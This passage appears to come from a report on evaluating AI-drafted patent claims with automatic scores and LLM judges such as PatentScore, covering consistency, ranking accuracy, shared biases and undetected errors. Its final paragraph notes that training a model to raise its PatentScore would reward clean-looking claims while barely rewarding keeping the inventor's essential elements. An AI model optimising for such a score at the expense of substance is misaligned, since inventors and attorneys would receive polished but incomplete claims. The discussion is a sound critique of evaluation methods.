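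Automatic scores are also easier to keep consistent. Two attorneys may apply a scale differently, and one attorney may become stricter after a long day, while a fixed program applies the same rule to every draft. LLM judges can vary between runs, but averaging repeated grades, as PatentScore does, reduces the variation.

The strongest argument for trusting automatic scores is that a judge can be unreliable on single drafts and still rank systems correctly. Suppose one system always writes the better draft, and the judge picks that draft only 62% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, it has about a 99% chance of picking the better system's draft in most of 100 comparisons.

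In the pointer study of dependent claims, Yoo and colleagues found that automatic measures of structure ranked four systems in the same order as two patent practitioners did, which is some evidence that such measures work in practice. The practitioners agreed substantially with each other (kappa = 0.67). But the four systems differed greatly in structure, which made them easy to rank.

Averaging scores over many drafts doesn't remove a bias that affects every draft. If a judge gives longer claims higher scores, it will favor the system that writes them. Averaging also doesn't correct for errors the scorer can't detect. If one system regularly drops an essential element but writes otherwise clean claims, PatentScore could rank it first even on a very large sample.

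An automatic score is riskier to trust when developers use it to improve a model as well as to measure it. *Vibe Patenting* concludes that a higher judge score doesn't establish that a professional would find the draft better. Training a model to raise its PatentScore would teach it to write clear, correctly punctuated claims, but would barely reward it for keeping the inventor's essential elements or leaving out elements it made up.
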